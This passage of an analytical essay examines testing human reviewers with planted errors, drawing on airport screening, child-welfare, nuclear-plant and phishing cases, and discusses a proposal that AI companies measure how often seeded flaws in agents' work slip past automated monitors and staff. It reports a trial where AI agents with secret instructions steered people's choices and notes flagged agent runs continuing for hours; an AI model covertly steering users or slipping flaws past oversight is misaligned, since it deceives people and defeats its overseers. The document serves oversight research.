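All these participants knew they were in a study. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, looked instead at a working hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff there decide which reports to investigate, and a computer tool shows them a score that estimates the risk to the child. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2022 study of the same hotline, explains that a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some scores.

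Staff followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Nobody had planted the errors, so the staff had no test to suspect. A high override rate alone could have come from general distrust of the tool, but the difference between right and wrong scores shows that staff could to some extent tell them apart.

Child welfare staff often investigated a report even when a fault in the tool made the score too low. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, gives two likely reasons. The fault affected the information about a family's previous contact with child welfare services, and staff could look up the correct records themselves. They had also been doing the job before the tool arrived, so they knew how to judge a report without a score.

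These reasons only partly explain why the hotline staff did better than the Greek teachers. The teachers also had the correct information in front of them and an average of about 20 years' grading experience. The stakes were different, since a missed case at the hotline could leave a child in danger, while the teachers were grading a fictional student. A risk score is also only one factor in a decision, while a grade of 5 out of 10 is the decision itself, which can be accepted without further thought.

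The two results may not conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared wrong scores with right ones, while the teachers' study compared an AI's error with a colleague's. The hotline staff could have overridden wrong scores more often than right ones and still followed many of the wrong ones, so their higher override rate for wrong scores doesn't show what share of errors they caught.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and finds that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If a tester changes a score from 9 to 12 on a 20-point scale and the caseworker makes the right decision, the caseworker may have caught the error or may never have used the score. To test whether reviewers resist a wrong score, the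 tester has to seed scores that they would normally act on, such as a very low score for a family with an alarming history.

### What a single session can't show about months of approval

The experiments with planted errors were short, and the AI in them was very unreliable.

| Experiment | AI outputs each person judged | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greek teachers | 1 | 100% |
| Emissions figures | 10 | 40% or 70% |
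| Coding agent | 6 | 67%, half of them with a visible failure |

The benefits reviewer, by contrast, sees a flawed case about once every ten weeks. The prevalence effect alone suggests that she would miss a larger share of errors than someone who sees one every few minutes. She also has time to form habits, which participants in a session of an hour or two do not.

Before running the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These are recollections from a few people, but they describe a change over weeks that the coding study could not reproduce.

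Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use also weakens the abilities that reviewers need. People who stop doing a task lose practice at it, so they know less when they judge the AI's work. Agents that repeatedly ask for permission produce "approval fatigue", in which users stop reading what they approve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying point in 1983, that automation leaves operators least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues report no new measurements of reviewers. Experience could also improve their reviewing, because a reviewer who learns what kinds of cases an AI gets wrong can check those more carefully.

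The hotline staff could catch the tool's errors on their own partly because they had learned the job without it. Staff who join later and have only ever worked with a score may not do as well, and testing the current staff can't show whether they will.

An organisation could measure the change by introducing an AI system in stages. Suppose the benefits office randomly splits 120 reviewers into three groups of 40. One group starts reviewing AI recommendations at once, one after three months and one after six. Until they start, reviewers decide applications by themselves. Shortly after the last group starts, every reviewer receives the same ten seeded errors over two weeks. The office can then compare people who have reviewed AI recommendations for six months with people who have just begun.

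Each group would judge 400 seeded items. If reviewers' true hit rates vary by about 8 percentage points, chance would typically move the difference between two groups by 3.5 points. A fall from 80% among newcomers to 70% after six months would therefore be well above what chance typically produces. Testing everyone in the same fortnight matters because the AI may change too. If the office tested one group in January and again in July, it could not tell whether a fall in the hit rate came from reviewers becoming careless or from an update that made the AI's output more convincing.

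### A proposal for AI companies

Long runs of approval are now common at the companies that build AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that these companies report how well their staff catch seeded flaws. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems and so has some interest in seeing more testing. The paper uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, including reviewing work and taking decisions. Anthropic reports that its own AI now writes more than 90% of the code that goes into its products and tools.

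People review very little of what these agents do. Automated monitors read the records first and flag suspicious ones, and further automated filtering decides which of those a person sees. Pistillo and colleagues worked out the shares from the companies' own reports:

- At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the coding agents' work sessions went forward for review.
- At Anthropic, monitors on the most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 records a week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore read between one in a million and one in two million.

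A small share isn't proof of bad review, since 50 records a week might be enough if the monitors and filters always picked out the 50 worst. But the review then depends on which records the software selects and what a few people do with them, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of those people. Anthropic has said that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Testers have seeded flaws to see what the monitors miss, and Apollo has done so for systems at both companies.

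The first measure Pistillo and colleagues propose is the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, that get past both the monitors and the people. The wording of this end-to-end miss rate allows two different numbers. In one place, they count flaws that "neither AI monitors nor human personnel identify". At the rates in the baggage-scanner example, where the software flags 90% and people catch 80% of what it flags, 28% of flaws get through. Read literally, though, the quoted phrase counts only the 10% that the monitors overlooked, because a monitor identified the rest. The stated aim of taking human failures into account supports the 28% figure. A standard would have to specify that reading, because a company could otherwise report the 10% and leave out its reviewers' mistakes.

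One overall figure would also not show which layer is failing. If a company's monitors flag 60% of flaws and its staff confirm 90% of the flagged flaws, it stops 54% of all flaws. A company with the two rates reversed also stops 54%, but it needs better review, while the first needs better monitors.

Seeded flaws scattered across all the agents' activity would rarely reach a person. If the 50 records that people read at Anthropic were a random selection of the 100,000 flagged, only one flagged flaw in 2,000 would reach a reviewer. The real selection probably favours serious cases, but outsiders don't know by how much. As with the benefits office's 1% sample, putting seeded records directly in front of the reviewers would be simpler. One a week would give 52 results in a year. If the reviewers caught 42 of them, their true hit rate would probably lie between 68% and 89%, which is precise enough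 to judge the team.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report delays, which a seeded test could measure with the same items. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. This would count as a success in a simple tally of hits, but an agent can do a great deal in that time, so a tester should record when someone stopped the flawed action as well as whether anyone noticed it. Large numbers of flags would lengthen the delay, since reviewers reading 50 records a week would need about two years to read 5,000.

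### Testing the people who approve big decisions

The second measure covers decisions that a company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or shutting agents down. AI agents may prepare the proposal for a senior person to approve. Pistillo and colleagues suggest seeding flawed proposals and reporting the share that people override. A low share would suggest that the approvers are accepting whatever the agents propose.

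Some evidence suggests that AI agents could talk people into mistakes. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how many would have chosen it without the agent, or whether it was a bad option, so we can't tell from this figure how often the agents caused mistakes.

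Seeding errors in these proposals would be much harder than seeding them in code, partly because big decisions are rare. If a company planted five flawed proposals in a year and its managers overrode all five, their true override rate could still be as low as 55%. Experts may also disagree about whether a proposal is flawed, such as whether a research plan is wasteful or promising. The company would have to plant flaws that any competent person would accept as flaws once they saw them, such as a safety evaluation whose results don't support its conclusion, and those may be easier to catch than the flaws that matter.

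The test would also need to measure the managers' false alarm rate on sound proposals. A mistaken release could be hard to undo, so a rehearsal with invented proposals would be safer, although managers would know it was an exercise. Pistillo and colleagues warn that even disguised tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

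### What the law expects of human reviewers

Lawmakers already rely on people to catch AI errors. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the European Union's AI Act makes effective human oversight a main way of reducing risk. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret what a system produces, guard against automation bias, and intervene in, disregard or reverse its output. The summary mentions no duty to measure whether overseers have these abilities. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules include little about whether a person could realistically do all this at every decision.

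Seeded errors could supply some of the missing evidence. Planted false recommendations test for automation bias, and the hit rate is the share of them that reviewers reverse. But a reviewer may reject a false recommendation for a bad reason, so testers would also have to ask for her reasons to learn whether she understands why the AI was wrong.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that US regulators require comparable tests of people in other fields. They cite the law behind the testing of airport screeners and the rules for clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose contents the tester knows and the laboratory doesn't, or face sanctions. The laboratory rule is a weaker precedent than the airport one because laboratories usually know which samples are tests.

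There is no equivalent for AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly don't require them to disclose how much of their review and decision-making they have handed to AI. A California state agency has recommended mandatory reports on how independently AI agents work. Such reports would show how much people have delegated, but not whether a reviewer would notice an agent's mistake. Apollo proposes that the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence write a reporting standard that includes the seeded tests, and that outside examiners check the companies' results. The gap between the results of airports' own covert tests and those run from headquarters is a good reason for outsiders to also run the tests.

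## How reviewers adapt to being tested

Reviewers who are tested for years learn from the tests, and some of what they learn helps them catch real errors. A benefits reviewer may learn what a forged payslip looks like, or start reading every form to the end because a flaw could be on the last page. Other lessons help only with the test, such as the names of the invented applicants. Both kinds raise the hit rate on seeded items, so the office can't tell from a rising score which kind its reviewers are learning. Buser and colleagues could not determine from their data which kind explained the four-year rise in TIP scores at the European airport.

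The office could tell the two apart by also measuring the hit rate on new seeded errors, written by someone who has never seen the old ones, and the results of undercover applications that an outside team submits without telling the office when.

| How reviewers adapt | Old seeded items | New items by another author | Outside undercover tests | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They learn what flaws look like | Hit rate rises | Rises | Rises | False alarms stay level or fall |
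| They expect flaws and read more carefully | Rises | Rises | Rises | Decisions take longer, and the gain fades when seeding stops |
| They recognise the look of test items | Rises | Unchanged at first | Unchanged | Some rejections take only seconds |
| They memorise the library | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged | Items that have appeared most often show the largest gain |
| Someone tells them when tests are coming | Rises on test days | Rises on test days | Unchanged if the dates stay secret | Scores drop when the tester picks a surprise date |
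| They relax after learning that a case was no test | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls | Misses cluster just after the message |

Several of these can happen together. Suppose the hit rate on old items rises from 70% to 90% in two years, and reviewers catch 76% of new items that are as hard as the old ones were. About six of the 20 points carry over to unfamiliar flaws, and the other 14 are specific to the old items. But if reviewers have judged only 200 new items, the margin of error on the 76% is about six points either way, so perhaps nothing carried over. Reducing that margin to three points takes about 800 judgements.

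### Recognising the test

*Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) draws on two years of observation, interviews and video at an Italian airport. According to Riz à Porta and colleagues, Bassetti found that screeners recognised some projected images because they looked artificial. The guards also treated each projected image as a lesson for everyone and kept retelling stories about past ones.

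When screeners tell each other about test images, they can get better at detecting real threats or only at scoring well on the test. A screener who hears that a colleague missed a bomb inside a radio may look harder at radios, which would also help with a real bomb. Hearing that the software often puts guns in shoes may raise a screener's score without helping them find real guns.

Visible artefacts in the test images probably add little to the average score, since they raised the hit rate by only about one point at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. But that estimate covers only whether screeners find the threat. A screener may find a gun by ordinary searching, then notice that it passes through a shoe and realise it is a test before she presses the button. Her hit is genuine, but she has practised responding to a gun she knew was harmless.

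Houston's forensic laboratory measures whether analysts recognize tests by rewarding those who correctly guess that a case is one. An office that copies this method has to account for how rare real errors are. If it seeds errors in 2% of cases and one ordinary case in 10,000 is flawed, about 200 of every 201 flawed cases are tests, so a reviewer who guesses "test" whenever she sees a flaw will nearly always be right, however well the tests are disguised. The office learns more if the tester also makes harmless edits to some sound cases and it compares how often she suspects those of being tests with how often she suspects untouched ones.

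Reviewers can also identify seeded cases when the tester reuses them. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 4,000 cases a month, 1% of them seeded, and the tester draws the seeded cases from a library of 400. Each reviewer gets 40, and any two reviewers will have about four in common (40 × 40 / 400). Each real applicant goes to only one reviewer, so a name that two reviewers remember must belong to a test. By comparing names, the team could list a good part of the library even if no single case looked odd. Testers can prevent this by changing the name, address and figures each time they reuse a case and keeping only the type of flaw.

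Companies that pay people online to label pictures or text have a harder version of this problem. They hide check questions, whose answers they know, among the real ones, and refuse to pay workers who get too many wrong. If each ordinary question goes to three workers and each check question to 300, workers could identify the check questions by counting how many of them had seen each one. They could then answer those carefully and the others at random. The company would see excellent scores on the check questions but poor agreement among workers on the others. This gap is easy to compute and is the sign to look for.

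### Tip-offs

Reviewers don't need to recognise a test if someone warns them. At San Francisco airport, a private company, Covenant Aviation Security, employed the screeners under a TSA contract. In February 2003 a security breach emptied the largest terminal at an estimated cost of $800,000, and journalists then ran unauthorised tests of the checkpoints. TSA's deputy director at the airport responded by having the control centre tell checkpoint supervisors whenever covert testing began.

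Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-centre staff went further. They followed the testers by camera and on foot and sent descriptions of them to the checkpoints before they arrived, according to *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. TSA managers at the airport denied ordering this, but Covenant's staff gave the inspectors evidence that one of them had. The descriptions stopped when a Covenant employee refused to pass on any more and urged the company to step in. Supervisors were still told when testing had started until January 2005, when TSA banned that too.

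TSA began to investigate the scheme after a screener wrote a letter of complaint in November 2004. The test results had not exposed it, though they could have helped if anyone had compared them with the TIP scores. Screeners who know that testers are nearby probably look harder at every bag, so their hit rate on projected images should jump on the days of covert tests.

A tip-off can also look like vigilance. In April 2006, the inspector general's team had reached the third of 14 airports it was testing when a warning circulated in the industry about two people with a stack of fake IDs and boarding passes with altered dates. TSA's communications office forwarded it to about 388 staff. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but it had already reached at least 187 people, including four at airports still to be tested. Nobody told the testers, who could otherwise have changed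 their methods.

In the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), TSA replied that the warning had come from outside the agency and that its duty officer feared the pair were impostors. If they had been, spreading the word would have been right. The inspectors answered that TSA had not told the police, the FBI or its own intelligence staff about the pair, and concluded that the agency knew the message concerned a government test. Their argument suggests that in similar cases we can judge whether staff believed a threat was real by whether they reported it to people who could stop it or just warned colleagues who might fail a test.

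Employers send staff simulated phishing emails to see who clicks on a link, and these tests raise the same question. Suppose 10% of staff click on the first email and 5% on the twelfth. Staff may have become better judges of email, they may have learned the testing company's style, or someone in each team may be warning the rest. A warning would make clicks in a team stop almost at once. If staff had only learned the style, the click rate would rise again when someone else wrote the email. Only better judgement would keep the rate low both with a new writer and among people who read the email before any colleague did.

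A trial could measure how much of the effect of testing lasts. An employer would randomly assign 3,000 staff to receive monthly simulated phishing emails, the same emails with a short lesson after each click, or neither. After a year, everyone would get one new email written by someone else. Suppose 10% of the untested group and 7% of a tested group click. With 1,000 people in each group, that three-point gap is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But 70 people in the tested group would still click, and a single click may be enough for a fraud to succeed.

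### Four wins at a nuclear weapons plant

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. Its guards practise against mock attackers, using laser equipment that registers hits. Each live exercise cost $50,000 to $85,000 at the time, so the plant relied mostly on computer simulations and ran a few live exercises to check them. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks. The simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, and the site's federal manager became suspicious.

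*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Energy, which owns the plant, found that two participating guards had been allowed to watch simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. Both denied that this had influenced them. After the first attack, word of the order of the other three also spread among the guards. The inspectors called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

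The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that managers had leaked details of the tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would choose. Others described guards who covered their laser sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline, or put the batteries in backwards, so that they could not be "killed". The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no supporting documents, and the two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. The two said that a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak, because training concentrated on the most vulnerable places and the tests attacked the same ones. That explanation is reasonable for the older stories, but it can't account for the screening of the simulations.

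A forecast made before the test exposed the 2003 leak. An organisation that seeds errors can likewise write down the score it expects from each reviewer, based on past results and the known difficulty of the items, and investigate scores that are much higher or lower than expected.

In August 2012, after intruders had broken into Y-12, federal inspectors planned a written test of the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy, with the answers, in a guard's patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traced how it got there. Federal staff knew too little about guarding to check the questions, so the inspectors emailed the draft to the plant's main contractor. A manager there passed it to the guard company, where it reached captains, lieutenants and guards. The company's staff said they thought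 it was a training aid, although its heading called it a test and one officer's covering email warned that it "would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". The inspector general doubted the explanation but had no direct evidence that anyone meant to cheat.

The inspectors rewrote the test. They had found the leaked copy by luck, and a test could leak the same way in any office where only the people being tested know enough to check the questions. Retired staff or reviewers from another region could check them instead. If the tester must show a draft to several people, each person's copy can differ in one harmless detail, such as an invented applicant's rent, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

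### When the message says there was no test

Screeners may come to treat the message "no projection" as a sign that a bag is harmless. Buser and colleagues don't report measuring this, but a rough calculation shows why screeners would learn it from experience.

At the European airport, 2.9% of bags carried a projected item and about an eighth of those items were guns, so a projected gun appeared in roughly one bag in 280. Suppose that one bag in 100,000 contains a real gun, and that one in 1,000 contains a harmless object, such as a hairdryer, that looks enough like a gun for a screener to press the button. When the system then reports "no projection", the bag is a hundred times more likely to contain a harmless object than a real gun. A screener could see this message for years without ever finding a real gun. Yet the chance of a gun in such a bag is about 1%, nearly a thousand times the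 chance in an average bag.

Screeners should therefore search more carefully after the message, and the airport can see whether they do. If officers spend less time searching a bag after the message as they gain years of TIP experience, they have probably learned the wrong lesson. Covert tests can check the outcome directly, because a real object in a bag always produces the message "no projection". Buser and colleagues add that frequent covert tests make screeners expect real threats.

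The danger also exists after a hit, when the screener has to look again at a bag she may feel she has already dealt with. Reviewers would also have to take a second look in a benefits office that alters real applications, since a reviewer who catches the planted error must then decide the original application. The tester can check for this danger by planting a second, different error in some of those originals. If reviewers catch 80% of errors in ordinary cases but only 60% in these, about 80 cases of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

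### Why a reviewer needs something to find

Seeded errors also change a reviewer's incentive to check carefully. Suppose that checking a case costs her 5 cents of effort, about ten seconds at $18 an hour, and that approving it unread costs her nothing. If the AI never made a mistake, no reward for catching mistakes, however large, would make checking worthwhile, because she would never collect it. She would stop looking, and nobody would notice if the AI started making mistakes. Seeded errors give her a reason to check, because she can earn the reward by catching them even when the AI makes no mistakes.

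Let *s* be the share of cases that are seeded, *c* the cost of checking one case and *R* the reward for each seeded error caught. If she catches every error that she checks for, checking earns her *s* × *R* − *c* per case on average. It is worth doing when

*R* > *c* / *s*

At a seeding rate of 2%, the reward must exceed 0.05/0.02, or $2.50.

The office could pay for catching real errors instead, but because only one case in 10,000 contains one, it would have to pay $500 for each. With 44,000 cases a year, the reviewer catches 880 seeded errors at $2.50 each or about 4.4 real ones at $500 each. Either way she earns $2,200 on average, just enough to compensate her for the effort of checking. Seeding spreads the payment over hundreds of errors instead of a handful, so her income depends on her care and hardly at all on luck. A reviewer paid only for real errors would encounter none in about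 one year in 80.

A reward alone would backfire, because the easiest way to catch every seeded error is to reject everything. The table compares a reviewer's average earnings per case when the reward is $3.

| What the reviewer does | No deduction for wrong rejections | 10 cents deducted for each wrong rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every case | 1 cent | 1 cent |
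| Rejects everything unread | 6 cents | −3.8 cents |

For checking to beat blind rejection, the deduction must exceed *c*/(1 − *s*), which here is about 5.1 cents.

Real reviewers miss errors and raise false alarms. For a reviewer like Reviewer A at the start, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a 10-cent deduction raises the required reward to about $3.43. The ratio of reward to deduction also sets how readily she rejects. With these sums, a missed seeded error costs her 34 times as much as a false alarm, so an ideal reviewer of her ability would wrongly reject about 8% of sound applications instead of 5%. A reward of $3.80 and a deduction of 21 cents would keep her at her present rates. The deductions also require an independent person to confirm which rejections were wrong, and the same budget has to cover that work.

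Seeded errors test a reviewer's vigilance only if she can't tell which cases are tests. If she recognises some of the seeded items at a glance, she may reject those without checking anything else.

| Share of seeded items she recognises | Her hit rate if she checks nothing | Reward needed to make her check the other cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $2.50 |
| Half | 50% | $4.95 |
| Nine in ten | 90% | $24.55 |

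In the last row, the reviewer has an excellent score and no reason to read any real applications, so a bonus for high scores would pay her to skip them.

The calculation applies to reviewers who care only about money and effort, and few do. Staff at the child-welfare hotline overrode wrong scores without any bonus, and in the emissions experiment a small prize for the most accurate tenth changed nothing. It is not known whether paying reviewers for each seeded error they catch helps them detect real ones, so an office would have to test this on its own staff. The calculation is still useful for spotting schemes that can't work, such as rewarding hits without penalizing wrong rejections.

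### Feedback, penalties and resentment

Riz à Porta and colleagues note that research on other jobs links regular feedback to motivation, and they suggest that TIP could improve detection by motivating reviewers. Feedback also tells reviewers which cases were tests, and the more detail it gives, the faster they can compile a list of them. An office can keep most of the benefit by giving feedback on misses later and in a different form. For example, the tester could tell a reviewer at the end of the month that she missed three of five income errors and show her fresh examples, without naming the applicants whose invented incomes she overlooked.

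Most organisations use a pass mark instead of paying for each item, which gives reviewers less reason to stay vigilant once their result is certain. Suppose a reviewer needs 70 hits out of 100 and can see her running total. If she catches 80% of the seeded errors, she will have passed after about 88 of them, and the last 12 can't change her result. A colleague who has missed 35 of the first 80 can no longer pass. The tester should hide the running total and look for hit rates that fall late in the scoring period among reviewers whose result is already certain.

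Penalties can also lose their force. At the Italian airport, managers sometimes sent guards formal letters about poor TIP results. The guards disputed the way the airport calculated the results, and because they did so together, nobody had to be ashamed of a letter, and people showed theirs to colleagues. Guards could also get letters for being unkind to passengers, or for letting through a prohibited but harmless object to keep the queue moving, so a letter may have reflected the conflicting demands of the job more than the person who received it. Bassetti writes that a change involving TIP had unplanned effects there, which may escalate workers' resistance.

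The guards' complaint may well have been fair, since luck has a large effect on a score based on a few dozen items. Someone who has to retrain because of bad luck has good reason to distrust the next result. An office can reduce this distrust by publishing the formula, reporting each score with its confidence interval, and letting reviewers challenge any item. Challenges also help the tester, because some will show that a planted flaw wasn't actually a flaw.

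Reviewers who resent being tested may show it first in a higher false alarm rate. A reviewer who thinks the office is trying to catch her out can protect herself by rejecting every doubtful case and leaving the decision to her supervisor. Her hit rate improves, but the queue grows and honest applicants wait longer.

Managers adapt too, and they can do more damage than a single reviewer. In San Francisco, the control centre's alerts came from people senior to the screeners. At Y-12, the guard company's fee depended partly on an evaluation of its performance, and its staff helped plan the exercises its guards took part in. If an organisation rewards supervisors for their teams' scores, it shouldn't tell them when the tests will take place.

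### Countermeasures and their limits

The obvious remedy for a stale library is to replace its cases. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its projected images each year. If it replaced exactly 10%, starting with the oldest, 60% of the original images would still have been in use after four years. Faster renewal is expensive, especially at high seeding rates. To avoid showing any reviewer the same case twice, an office needs 44 cases a year at a rate of 0.1%, which a single expert could write, and 1,320 at 3%.

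Renewing the items also means that new scores can't be compared directly with old ones, because nobody yet knows how hard the new items are. The tester can estimate this by using old and new items together for a few months. But reviewers who have learned the old items find them easier than they once did, so the comparison should rely on recently hired reviewers, who are seeing both sets for the first time.

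Predictable timing is easier to fix. If the software places exactly one seeded case in every block of 50, a reviewer who has just caught one can relax until the next block. If it instead gives each case an independent 2% chance of being seeded, the reviewer can't use past tests to predict the next one. The drawback is that the number of tests varies, and about 36% of runs of 50 cases will contain none.

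If the test rate varies from week to week, reviewers can infer when tests are rare, which they can't do if the rate is constant and the timing is random. Suppose the rate alternates between 2% and 0.5%. A reviewer who has gone through 200 cases without a test has evidence of about 20 to 1 that the current rate is 0.5%, because such a run happens 37% of the time at that rate and only 2% of the time at the higher one. At 0.5%, the reward must be $10 to make checking worthwhile, compared with $2.50 at 2%.

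Independent covert tests are the best protection against all the adaptations that raise only reviewers' test scores, because outsiders can use methods and items that the reviewers have never seen. But such tests are rare, and somebody always has to know about them. The DHS inspector general decided to keep giving airport security directors advance notice, partly as a courtesy and partly to avoid conflicts with airport operations. If each person who knows has a 3% chance of letting something slip, a test leaks 6% of the time when two people know about it and 46% of the time when 20 do. San Francisco's new rule still let TSA tell the control centre that testing had begun and relied on the staff there not to pass it on. It would be safer to keep the notice in a sealed record that one duty officer may open only if something goes wrong.

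The incentives that spoil the seeded tests can also spoil the outside ones. If the result of a covert test affects a manager's bonus or a contractor's fee, that person gains from finding out the date in advance. The tester can keep the outside results out of pay decisions and use them to decide how far to trust the seeded scores.
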